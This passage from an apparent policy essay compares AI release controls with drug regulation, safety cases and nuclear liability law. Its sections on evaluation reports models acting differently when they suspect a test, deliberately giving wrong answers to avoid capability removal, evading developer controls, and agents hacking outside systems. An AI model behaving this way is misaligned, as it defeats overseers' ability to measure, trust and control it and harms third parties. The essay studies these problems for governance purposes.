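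The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that officials have secret discretion with no stated limits. They could, for example, give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while a competitor with ties to the president's family launched its own. The Center does not allege that either has happened. It notes that the Department of Defense has been fighting Anthropic in court since February, trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Because the criteria are unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether a restriction on Anthropic reflects the danger of its models or that dispute.

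### What drug law has that the release controls lack

A drug company can read the rules on what counts as an adequate study before it spends anything on trials, and plan its evidence to match. An AI developer that is not part of the framework cannot do this, and outsiders cannot compare two decisions to check that officials treated similar models alike.

Drug trials also measure something that matters to patients, such as survival, or a surrogate like tumour size that researchers can later check against survival. Tests of frontier models measure whether a model can break into a practice network or answer hard questions about virology. These scores are surrogates too, but nobody has the data to say how many real attacks correspond to a given score. If a new model scores 20 points higher than the last one, a regulator can't tell whether that makes an attack slightly or much more likely.

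OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 also lacked the representative sample that a drug trial needs, because the company selected partners for being trustworthy. Trusted partners may discover that a model deletes files or invents results, and they can use the time to repair their own systems if the model is good at finding security flaws. But they are unlikely to reveal how criminals would use it, because this kind of preview excludes criminals. The preview was also short. Axios reported the go-ahead after twelve days, whereas trials of long-term medicines follow some patients for a year.

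If the FDA refuses or withdraws an approval, the company can demand reasons, ask for a hearing and go to court. Such appeals can harm the public, as when the maker of Makena used these rights to keep an ineffective drug on sale for years. But AI developers have very little such protection. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the statute that normally lets courts review agency actions. The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

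The largest gap in the American controls on AI is before release. FDA can block even the first human trial of a drug, while the AI controls apply when a company offers a model to customers. In this respect they resemble US drug law before 1962. Before release, the company's own staff can use the model to write code and run experiments, often giving it access to valuable internal systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained in a September letter to the Senate that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The groups want models to be independently examined before internal as well as external deployment.

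### When a model suspects a test

Language models can behave differently in a test than in real use, whereas a patient's liver reacts to a drug in the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. Models can do this because their training data includes a great deal about how researchers test language models, and they can recognise the signs. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. For a randomly chosen test and real conversation, the best model rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. The models in that study are now several generations old.

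The effect on a clean test record follows from the rule of three, which normally puts the upper limit at about 3/n. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in a share s of the actual tests and a share f of real conversations. Only the n(1 − s) tests that it took for real use tell us anything, and it can misbehave only in the 1 − f of real conversations that it takes for real. The upper limit then becomes

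$$\frac{3}{n}\times\frac{1-f}{1-s}$$

With 3,000 clean tests and no suspicion, the limit is 1 in 1,000. If the model suspects 90% of the tests and 10% of real conversations, the limit rises to 9 in 1,000. If it suspects every test, the clean record doesn't limit the rate. If it is equally suspicious in both settings, the limit returns to 1 in 1,000, because suspicion weakens the evidence only to the extent that the model can tell tests from real use.

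Suspicion can also spoil tests of a model's abilities. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research let models read a document explaining that a high arithmetic score would lead developers to remove some of the models' abilities. Several models then deliberately gave wrong answers. A low score for hacking or biology may therefore reflect either inability or deliberate underperformance.

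Car regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2015 EPA announced that Volkswagen had installed software that detected official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The fraud came to light because West Virginia University researchers had measured emissions with portable instruments while driving the cars. The equivalent for AI is to monitor real use or build tests from it. Developers can also look inside the model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with suspecting a test and found that the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

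None of these methods gives a regulator a conclusive result before launch. Monitoring real use requires a release, or at least a period of use inside the company, and researchers who suppress an internal pattern cannot be sure they have found all the relevant ones. This strengthens the case for checks before and during internal use, because a company's staff give a model long stretches of ordinary work, which looks less like a test.

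### Who must prove what under the four texts

The proposals before Congress set the burden of proof differently, as chemical laws do. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that this was only seven weeks after a discussion draft. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. On 19 November, Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which is now a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Anthropic's draft became public in October, when Politico obtained it.

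| Text | Who produces the evidence | Who must persuade whom | What holds meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer must win approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department | The model stays unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The developer must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Tests come before internal or external deployment |
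| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Commerce must conclude that a model is dangerous enough to block | The developer may release the model |
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay | Commerce must persuade a federal court of an imminent risk | The model stays available |

**The MONITOR Act** comes closest to drug law after 1962. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect put the administration's current practice into statute. Schiff argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. CSIS also describes the view that later prevailed in Washington, that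 heavy regulation would chill American AI development.

Peltzman's complaint about the 1962 amendments applies here too, because a late licence deprives everybody of the model in the meantime. The length of the delay depends on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar proposal, warns that such a gate is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. Suppose that five developers each submit a model every two months and that a review takes one team six weeks. The 30 reviews a year would take 180 weeks of work and require at least four expert teams. With fewer teams, a licensing law would leave models waiting for release. If the law allowed release by default, the number of unexamined models in use would grow instead, as happened with chemicals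 under TSCA.

**The SAFE AI Act** is the strongest of the three bills, according to Hashim and colleagues. Government staff would test models inside the companies before internal deployment, which would close the largest gap in the present controls. CAISI could also set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources that go into a model, and require a stated level of human oversight. Enforcing a limit on growth would require a measure of capability or of inputs such as computing power, but not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Choosing the limit would still involve a guess about what rate is too fast.

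In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy makes an ordinary burden-of-proof case for the bill, arguing that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. The draft's biggest weakness is timing. The secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other provisions would take effect only after 18 months, while the improvised regime has taken shape in six months.

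**The FRONTIER Act** leaves more to outside verifiers, and the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so Congress should create a competitive market of verifiers instead of writing fixed rules. The Office of Rep. Obernolte similarly argues that the July version spares smaller firms one-size-fits-all mandates by covering only developers that spend heavily on AI research. The groups behind the September letter object that the government should set the standards, not the companies. They have a point, because a verifier without a standard can report its findings but can't say whether the model passed.

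The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* also brings back probability, because it treats mitigation as acceptable when a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That comparison requires some view of how likely the catastrophe is. In the asbestos case the court at least had EPA's figures to criticise, but a verifier applying this test could reach almost any answer by adjusting a probability it never writes down.

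The July version would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the discussion draft behind the July version the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state law made the draft, as written, worse than nothing. None of the December bills overrides stronger state laws.

### Anthropic's draft and the burden on the government

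According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours from the end of their assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

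Commerce would then have to petition a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the department would need its own detailed case, separate from the evaluators' findings, and that the court would decide every question "without deference" to either. The judge would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

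The threshold specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely. If a model added a 1% chance a year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, yet a judge could reasonably say that a 1% chance is not imminent. A second model that was certain to contribute to 40 deaths would fall below the threshold. For the first model, Commerce would also need to defend the 1% figure against a well-funded opponent. OSHA was in much the same position after the benzene ruling, except that it had decades of data on sick workers.

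Hashim reports other objections to the draft. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock expects them to compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model for catastrophic risk, so the federal petition would be the only route. Hashim also praises the draft's security provisions and says it addresses containment failures and automated AI research, which the July FRONTIER Act did not.

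Anthropic defends the draft as a set of sensible policies that it has advocated since June. In New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), a company spokesperson stresses the duties to test the most powerful models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the language on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

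Anthropic, whose models Commerce took offline in June, has an understandable interest in court review, but the Center for American Progress, which has no such stake, wants it too. They disagree about timing. Under Anthropic's draft, a model stays in use while the government tries to win its case, and some harms could happen in that period. The Center would give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to court review. That seems the better arrangement when a harm might be irreversible, because a court can lift a mistaken restriction but cannot undo an attack. If the restriction lasts a few weeks, the developer loses revenue and the public loses a useful tool for that time.

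### Safety cases

If a law requires a developer to prove something, the leading candidate for the form of proof is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. British law adopted safety cases for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended that each platform's operator set out the platform's main hazards and show how it controlled them. A safety case may contain probabilities, but it can also rest on physical limits, tests and procedures, so it suits hazards whose risk can't be fully calculated.

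*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments an AI developer could make for a model's safety. The model may be unable to cause a catastrophe. If it is able, the controls around it may be strong enough to prevent one. If the controls are not enough, the model may be trustworthy in the relevant situations. The developer might also rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned credibility as advisers.

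A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens these arguments to different degrees. It most weakens the claim that the model is trustworthy, since a model that behaves well only under observation would produce the same record as a trustworthy one. It also weakens the argument from inability if the model might be hiding what it can do. The argument from control is weakened least, because researchers test controls by instructing a model to get past them. These tests don't depend on the model's good behaviour, although they do depend on it making a real effort.

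A developer worried about biological weapons might argue that an amateur needs help with several difficult steps, that the model's filters block such help, and that staff would notice someone who kept trying. Each claim needs evidence. For the filters, Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a system it calls constitutional classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get round a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4% in a test with 10,000 machine-written prompts.

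Whether 4.4% is good enough depends on the rest of the argument. An attacker can try again, and if twenty attempts each had an independent 4.4% chance, at least one would succeed with a probability of

$$1 - 0.956^{20} \approx 0.59$$

Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that stops one prompt tends to stop similar ones. A single forbidden answer is also far from enough to build a weapon. Still, the calculation shows why the third claim matters. If staff close an account after three suspicious attempts, the figure falls to about 13%, at least until the attacker opens another. A good safety case shows these dependencies so that a critic can challenge a particular step.

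Safety cases can also be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that it was full of errors and had missed the fire hazard, largely because the people who compiled it assumed that a plane with a long service record must be safe. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that the format encourages this because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that they should try to show it is unsafe instead.

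The remedy is a capable opponent, which is one reason to prefer the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators to auditors whom the developer chooses and pays. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with only about five frontier developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch.

### "Cannot rule it out"

Anthropic made the best-known attempt to decide such a question without a probability. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, including better protection against theft of the model and filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make such weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for every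 earlier model but could no longer do so for Opus 4, so it activated the safeguards without having established that the model could provide such help.

In one of Anthropic's tests, for example, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. Under its threat model, Anthropic considered an improvement of up to 2.8 times acceptable and one of 5 times a significant additional risk. The result was therefore within the acceptable range, but the groups were so small that a few different participants could have moved it above 2.8 times.

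The rule reverses the usual burden of proof, because missing evidence leads to more protection instead of less. It also rests on an unstated estimate, since somebody had to decide that 2.8 was tolerable. The strict standard was bearable because failing it had fairly minor consequences. Anthropic could still sell Opus 4, with some extra computing costs and some refusals of harmless questions. A rule that produces many false alarms may be sensible if a false alarm only adds an unnecessary filter, but it is much harder to defend if a false alarm keeps a useful product off the market. OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025, when it applied stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice.

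The standard soon stopped distinguishing one model from another. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version, saying its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". They had enough biological knowledge to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. A longer trial in a real laboratory, which Anthropic had supported, also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

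The new policy relies less on showing that a model has not crossed set thresholds. Anthropic instead publishes regular risk reports, which describe a model's capabilities, the ways it might cause harm and the safeguards in place, and then estimate the overall risk in words. This estimate is more informative than a statement that nobody can rule something out, but the company that makes it also sells the model. Anthropic also dropped its earlier promise to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, partly because competitors had made no such promise.

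The February explanation raises a problem for the draft bill that Anthropic circulated later in the year. If the available tests cannot show that a model's biological risk is high, Commerce would have little evidence to give a judge who must find that the risk is imminent.

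## Nuclear accidents: strict liability with a cap

A blocking order, a licence and a safety case all require somebody to judge the danger before anyone is hurt. Strict liability instead lets the operator go ahead and makes it pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. In theory, no official has to estimate the probability of an accident, because the operator has good reason to do so itself. This reasoning fails for nuclear power, because one accident can cost far more than the operator owns.

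### Care, and how much of the activity to do

Economists usually describe reasonable care as the amount that minimises the total cost of precautions and accidents,

$$x + p(x)h$$

where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm. To decide whether a firm was negligent, a court must work out the best x and compare it with what the firm did, so it needs some idea of p(x). Under strict liability, as Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out, the court needs only to observe the harm. The firm pays for both the precautions and the accidents, so it has reason to look for the minimum itself. It also has reason to take precautions that a court would never hear about, such as replacing an old crane that no victim could prove was unfit.

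The economist Steven Shavell is best known for arguing that liability rules affect how much of an activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it. Suppose a contractor can break rock with explosives or with machines. Explosives save $2,000 a job, but even with reasonable care they cause an average of $3,000 in damage to neighbouring houses. Under negligence, a careful contractor doesn't pay for that damage, so it uses explosives and society loses $1,000 a job. Under strict liability, the contractor would have to pay the $3,000, so it uses machines. Shavell (1980) argues in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that, for the same reason, careful drivers who owe nothing for accidents will drive too much.

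Strict liability has the opposite weakness when victims can also reduce the danger. If drivers pay for every accident with a careful pedestrian, pedestrians have no financial reason to walk less beside busy roads. This matters little for nuclear power, because people who live near a reactor can do almost nothing to prevent an accident.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts apply strict liability to only a few activities, of which blasting is the standard example. They usually follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law. Under it, the activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. The rule comes from the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner's reservoir burst through an old shaft and flooded a neighbour's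 coal mines. The owner had to pay although he was not at fault.

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against the second condition, that the activity be uncommon. This condition exempts driving and hunting from strict liability, and some courts have also exempted firework displays and the transport of hazardous substances. Shavell finds no other country with such a condition and traces it to the advisers who drafted the first Restatement in 1938. The more people do a dangerous activity, the more total harm it causes, so it is strange to apply a more lenient rule to common activities.

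The first condition still requires a rough estimate of risk. A judge has to decide whether the danger that remains despite reasonable care is "highly significant", which depends on both the probability and the size of the harm. The danger must also be foreseeable, so a harm that nobody had imagined may fall outside the rule. Legislators can avoid both problems by naming the activity in a statute, as many countries have done for nuclear power.

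### The judgment-proof problem

A firm cannot pay more than it has. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm, the firm has $10 billion in assets, and a precaution costing $0.5 billion would cut the probability of the accident from 2% to 1%.

| | Without the precaution | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Firm's expected payment under strict liability | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
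| Firm's expected payment under negligence | $0.2 billion | Nothing | $0.2 billion |

Society would gain $1 billion from a precaution that costs $0.5 billion, but the firm would save only $0.1 billion, so it doesn't take it. The firm would need at least $50 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself.

The last row shows why Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, concludes that the problem is worse under strict liability than under negligence. A firm that takes reasonable care escapes liability for negligence, so the precaution saves it twice as much. In this example, a firm with $25 billion would take the precaution under negligence. But the court must be able to recognise the precaution as reasonable, and for that it would need the probabilities.

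Such a firm also has little reason to insure. If it bought full cover, nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. It may even choose to hold few assets. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company owned by two of its former employees. The plant contaminated its workers' air and the James River, and EPA imposed a fine of $3.8 million on the company, which was then worth $32.

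The law can make insurance compulsory. If the firm in the example had to buy $60 billion of cover at a fair price, taking the precaution would cut its premium from $1.2 billion to $0.6 billion, which would make the precaution worth taking. This works only if the insurer can see whether the firm has taken the precaution, because otherwise it charges the same premium either way. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that compulsory cover can then make firms less careful, because they have less of their own money at stake.

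### How the Price-Anderson Act works

When Congress considered nuclear liability in 1957, insurers had almost no accidents to learn from. A government study that year described a worst case with 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. Experts' guesses at the probability of a catastrophic accident ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion per reactor per year. Private insurers offered $60 million of cover, less than 1% of the property damage in the worst case. Reactor manufacturers such as General Electric and Westinghouse told Congress that they would not go ahead without protection from liability.

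The Price-Anderson Act, passed that September, added $500 million of government money to the insurers' $60 million and capped liability at the total. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a pool that operators fund only after an accident. Congress last extended the Act in 2024, through 2065. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current sums for large reactors.

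| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Pool | Operators, up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | Operators, up to 5% more | About $0.75 billion |
| **Cap on the industry's liability** | | **About $16.3 billion** |
| Anything above the cap | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The plant's operator is liable even if a supplier caused the accident, which gives victims one clear defendant. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must also give up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. In an accident that did $100 billion of harm, the industry would pay about 16% of the total. Operators would pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year into the pool, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years.

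The pool compensates victims much better than a single bankrupt utility could, but it weakens the incentive that justified strict liability. The owner of the failed reactor pays the same share as every other owner, at most $166 million per reactor. The precaution in the earlier example would save a company with one reactor only about $1.7 million in expected contributions, compared with $100 million without the pool. The company has a better reason to be careful, because its own reactor is worth billions, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects every plant. Operators also have a reason to watch one another, and since 1979 they have run an institute that inspects members' plants.

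The pool can also have a judgment-proof problem, because it relies on operators being able to pay later. By the early 2000s, limited liability companies had begun to own reactors, and in 2004 GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* examined how the insurance rules applied to them.

### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but the governor advised nearby pregnant women and families with young children to leave. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The insurers also settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last litigation ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, around half of the $140 million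 of private cover then available. They paid the plant's operator another $300 million for its damaged property, according to the Insurance Information Institute's *Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*.

No American accident has yet drawn on the operators' pool. After Three Mile Island, the first layer of insurance paid claims quickly, but they were too small to test the cap.

Claims for illness went much worse for the residents. About 2,000 of them sued, and in 1996 a federal judge dismissed their test cases because the plaintiffs had too little evidence that radiation had caused their diseases. Even under strict liability, victims have to prove causation. Suppose radiation raises people's lifetime chance of cancer from 40% to 41%. Among 100,000 exposed people, about 41,000 will get cancer, and radiation will have caused 1,000 of those cases. No patient can show that radiation was more likely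 than not the cause, so under the usual standard of proof the operator pays for none of the cancers. The operator then has too little reason to prevent the cancers radiation causes, even if it has enough money to pay for them.

### Fukushima and unlimited liability

Japan makes nuclear operators strictly liable without any cap. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, run by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). By April 2025 the company had paid ¥11.55 trillion (about $80 billion) in compensation, according to TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). About ¥3.5 trillion went to individuals, ¥0.4 trillion to people who had evacuated voluntarily, and ¥7.4 trillion mainly to businesses and for costs such as decontamination.

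TEPCO's net assets before the accident were only about ¥2.5 trillion. Japanese law had required financial security in advance, but TEPCO received just ¥188.9 billion under its indemnity contracts with the state, less than 2% of what it has paid out. The government set up a special corporation in 2011 to keep TEPCO solvent, and took a majority of the company's voting shares the next year. By April 2026 the corporation had given TEPCO almost ¥11.5 trillion, according to TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation*.

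TEPCO and other utilities are supposed to repay the state. Japan's Board of Audit calculated in November 2026 that repayment will take until at least fiscal 2050, and 15 years longer if TEPCO's share price stays at its present level (日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026)). Unlimited liability made TEPCO liable for the full cost, but victims got their money because the state lent its credit.

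Strict liability did help the claimants, who had a harder time suing the government. There they had to show that the state had wrongly failed to regulate TEPCO, and in 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable. A court in Osaka followed that ruling in September 2026, reasoning that regulation would probably not have prevented the accident. The 221 evacuees in that case had asked for ¥2.9 billion, and the court ordered TEPCO to pay some of them a total of about ¥90 million (张, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, 2026). Another 176 evacuees settled with TEPCO in August for an undisclosed sum that their lawyers called insufficient (The Japan Times, *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco*, 2026).

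The accident also casts doubt on the idea that liability makes firms find out about danger and act on it. Unlimited liability gave TEPCO's managers a reason to be careful, but they still made the wrong decision. In 2008 the company's own staff calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, far above its defences. The managers doubted that a wave that size was likely enough to justify the cost of a higher wall, so they asked for more research instead.

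### Does strict liability change conduct?

Nuclear accidents are too rare to answer this question, so researchers have looked at other hazards. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied workplace hazards, such as carcinogens, that cause disease many years later. A large company can avoid paying for these diseases by moving the dangerous work to a small firm, which may no longer exist when the workers fall ill. Ringleb and Wiggins linked the expansion of liability for such diseases between 1967 and 1980 to substantial growth in the number of small US firms in hazardous industries. This is consistent with companies deliberately avoiding liability, but it does not show why each firm was founded.

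*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) compared the number of people injured each year in toxic spills at plants in American states with strict liability and states with negligence rules. The number of states that held polluters strictly liable for cleaning up contaminated sites rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995. Adjusted for industry and population, injuries were more than twice as high under strict liability as under negligence. Comparing each state with itself over time reduced the difference, but strict liability was still associated with about 40% more injuries.

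This is probably because states with serious spills were more willing to adopt strict liability. Alberini and Austin therefore predicted each state's choice of law from factors such as its past spills, education levels and politics, and used the prediction in place of the actual law. The result reversed, and strict liability appeared to cut injuries by about half, although changes over the period offset part of this. In a separate analysis of states that already had strict liability, the improvement was slower, about 10% in five years.

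This finding deserves caution because its sign changes with the method. The method is valid only if past spills affect present injuries solely through a state's choice of law, which is doubtful, since a state with dangerous plants one year probably has them the next. But taking the simple comparison at face value would be worse, because states may adopt strict liability in response to the dangers they already face.

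In states with strict liability, a 1% increase in the number of small plants (fewer than 20 employees) was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of larger plants had no clear association with injuries. In states with negligence rules, injuries rose with the number of larger plants instead. This fits the theory that dangerous work moves to firms with few assets to lose, though the number of employees is only a rough guide to a firm's assets. The published version, *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002), adds that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, since existing ones may have taken on riskier work.

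The best evidence for compulsory insurance comes from Texas, which in 2001 began requiring oil and gas firms to insure against damage beyond their own assets. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms produced less and improved their environmental records substantially, while larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production. Shavell's theory predicts this result when insurers can observe how much care firms take. According to the American Economic Association, insurers set premiums by each driller's assets and safety history. Insurers had a safety history to use because Texas has many thousands of wells.

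### Insuring without a loss record

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that insurers normally need to classify risks, pool them and estimate their likelihood, and that states often have to act as the reinsurer of last resort for nuclear accidents. Private insurers nevertheless sold nuclear cover in 1957, mainly by limiting how much they could lose. Many companies shared each policy so that a reactor accident would not bankrupt any of them, and they excluded nuclear accidents from ordinary home and business insurance so that they would not also have to pay claims under those policies. The nuclear policy also has a lifetime limit for each site, now $500 million.

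Insurers did not know how likely an accident was, and they dealt with this partly by correcting the price later. They put a large share of each premium into a reserve and, after ten years, refunded to the operator whatever they had not needed. They also sent engineers to inspect plants, which showed them how careful operators were before they had data on accidents.

Insurers still base the initial premium on a guess. In 2025 a site with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of coverage. If insurers had no expenses and every accident exhausted the policy, they would break even at one accident per site about every 455 years. Since they also have to pay expenses and smaller claims, they must expect a full loss to be rarer than that.

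Nobody has to price the operators' pool in advance, because operators pay only after an accident. Congress only had to know how many reactors there were and how much each owner could afford. This is probably the most useful idea in the Act for harms without a usable probability, but it works only if there are enough solvent firms to share the cost and one accident does not ruin them all, for instance by leading governments to close every reactor.

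### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson say it makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is by relieving the industry of the cost of its worst accidents. Supporters answer that it gives victims a secure source of compensation, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide. Both can be true, but the size of the subsidy depends on the probability of those accidents, which strict liability was supposed to make it unnecessary to estimate.

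In a $100 billion accident, the cap would spare the industry about $84 billion. If such an accident happens once in a million reactor-years, this protection is worth an expected $84,000 per reactor a year. At once in 10,000 reactor-years, it is worth $8.4 million, or about a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour from a large reactor. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at around $600,000 per reactor a year in 2008, while the economists Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes estimated it at about $2.3 million in 1998. These sums are small compared with the cost of a reactor, but they would be much larger if accidents were more likely or more expensive than the estimates assume.

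Part of this protection would exist without the Act. A company whose only asset is one reactor could not pay $100 billion, so abolishing the cap would hardly change what it expects to lose. The Act's protection matters more to wealthy suppliers and to utilities with many assets, the firms that liability would otherwise influence most.

Opponents challenged the cap as arbitrary, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in 1978 in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that any ceiling would be arbitrary in some sense, because it had to rest on imponderables. The Court relied on expert opinion that an accident with damages above the cap was extremely unlikely, and on Congress's promise to act if one happened.

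The subsidy is more obvious for small reactors. Under the rules the Congressional Research Service described in 2025, a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would need no more than $74 million of insurance and would not contribute to the pool. The federal government would pay for further damage up to a total of $560 million, the same ceiling as in 1957. New designs with the shortest operating records could therefore have the least private money available to pay for an accident.

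## Bills to make AI developers strictly liable

The Price-Anderson Act makes clear whom victims of a severe reactor accident in the United States should sue. No statute does this for accidents with AI agents, although the Trump administration wants to rely on liability instead of new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best ensured if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lawmakers and campaigners have drafted several bills to make developers liable, some of which would apply even if the developer had taken reasonable care.

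### Gaps in the present law

AI agents have already harmed outsiders. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that 700 OpenAI agents hacked secure systems at Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure company, and that Google disclosed its Gemini model had hacked three companies during testing. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns in Stanciuc's report that nobody may be legally responsible when an agent does something that could be a crime if a person did it. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) adds that few precedents settle how careful a developer must be, or how it should share the blame with the business that uses its model.

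Victims can already sue for negligence. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) suggest that a company could plausibly be liable under existing law if its researchers asked a model to write a computer worm, which then escaped through a flaw in the company's containment and damaged millions of machines. Courts could also make liability strict by declaring frontier AI development abnormally dangerous. But courts rarely add activities to that category, and they typically don't apply strict liability to the maker of a dangerous object once it has left the maker's control.

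### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

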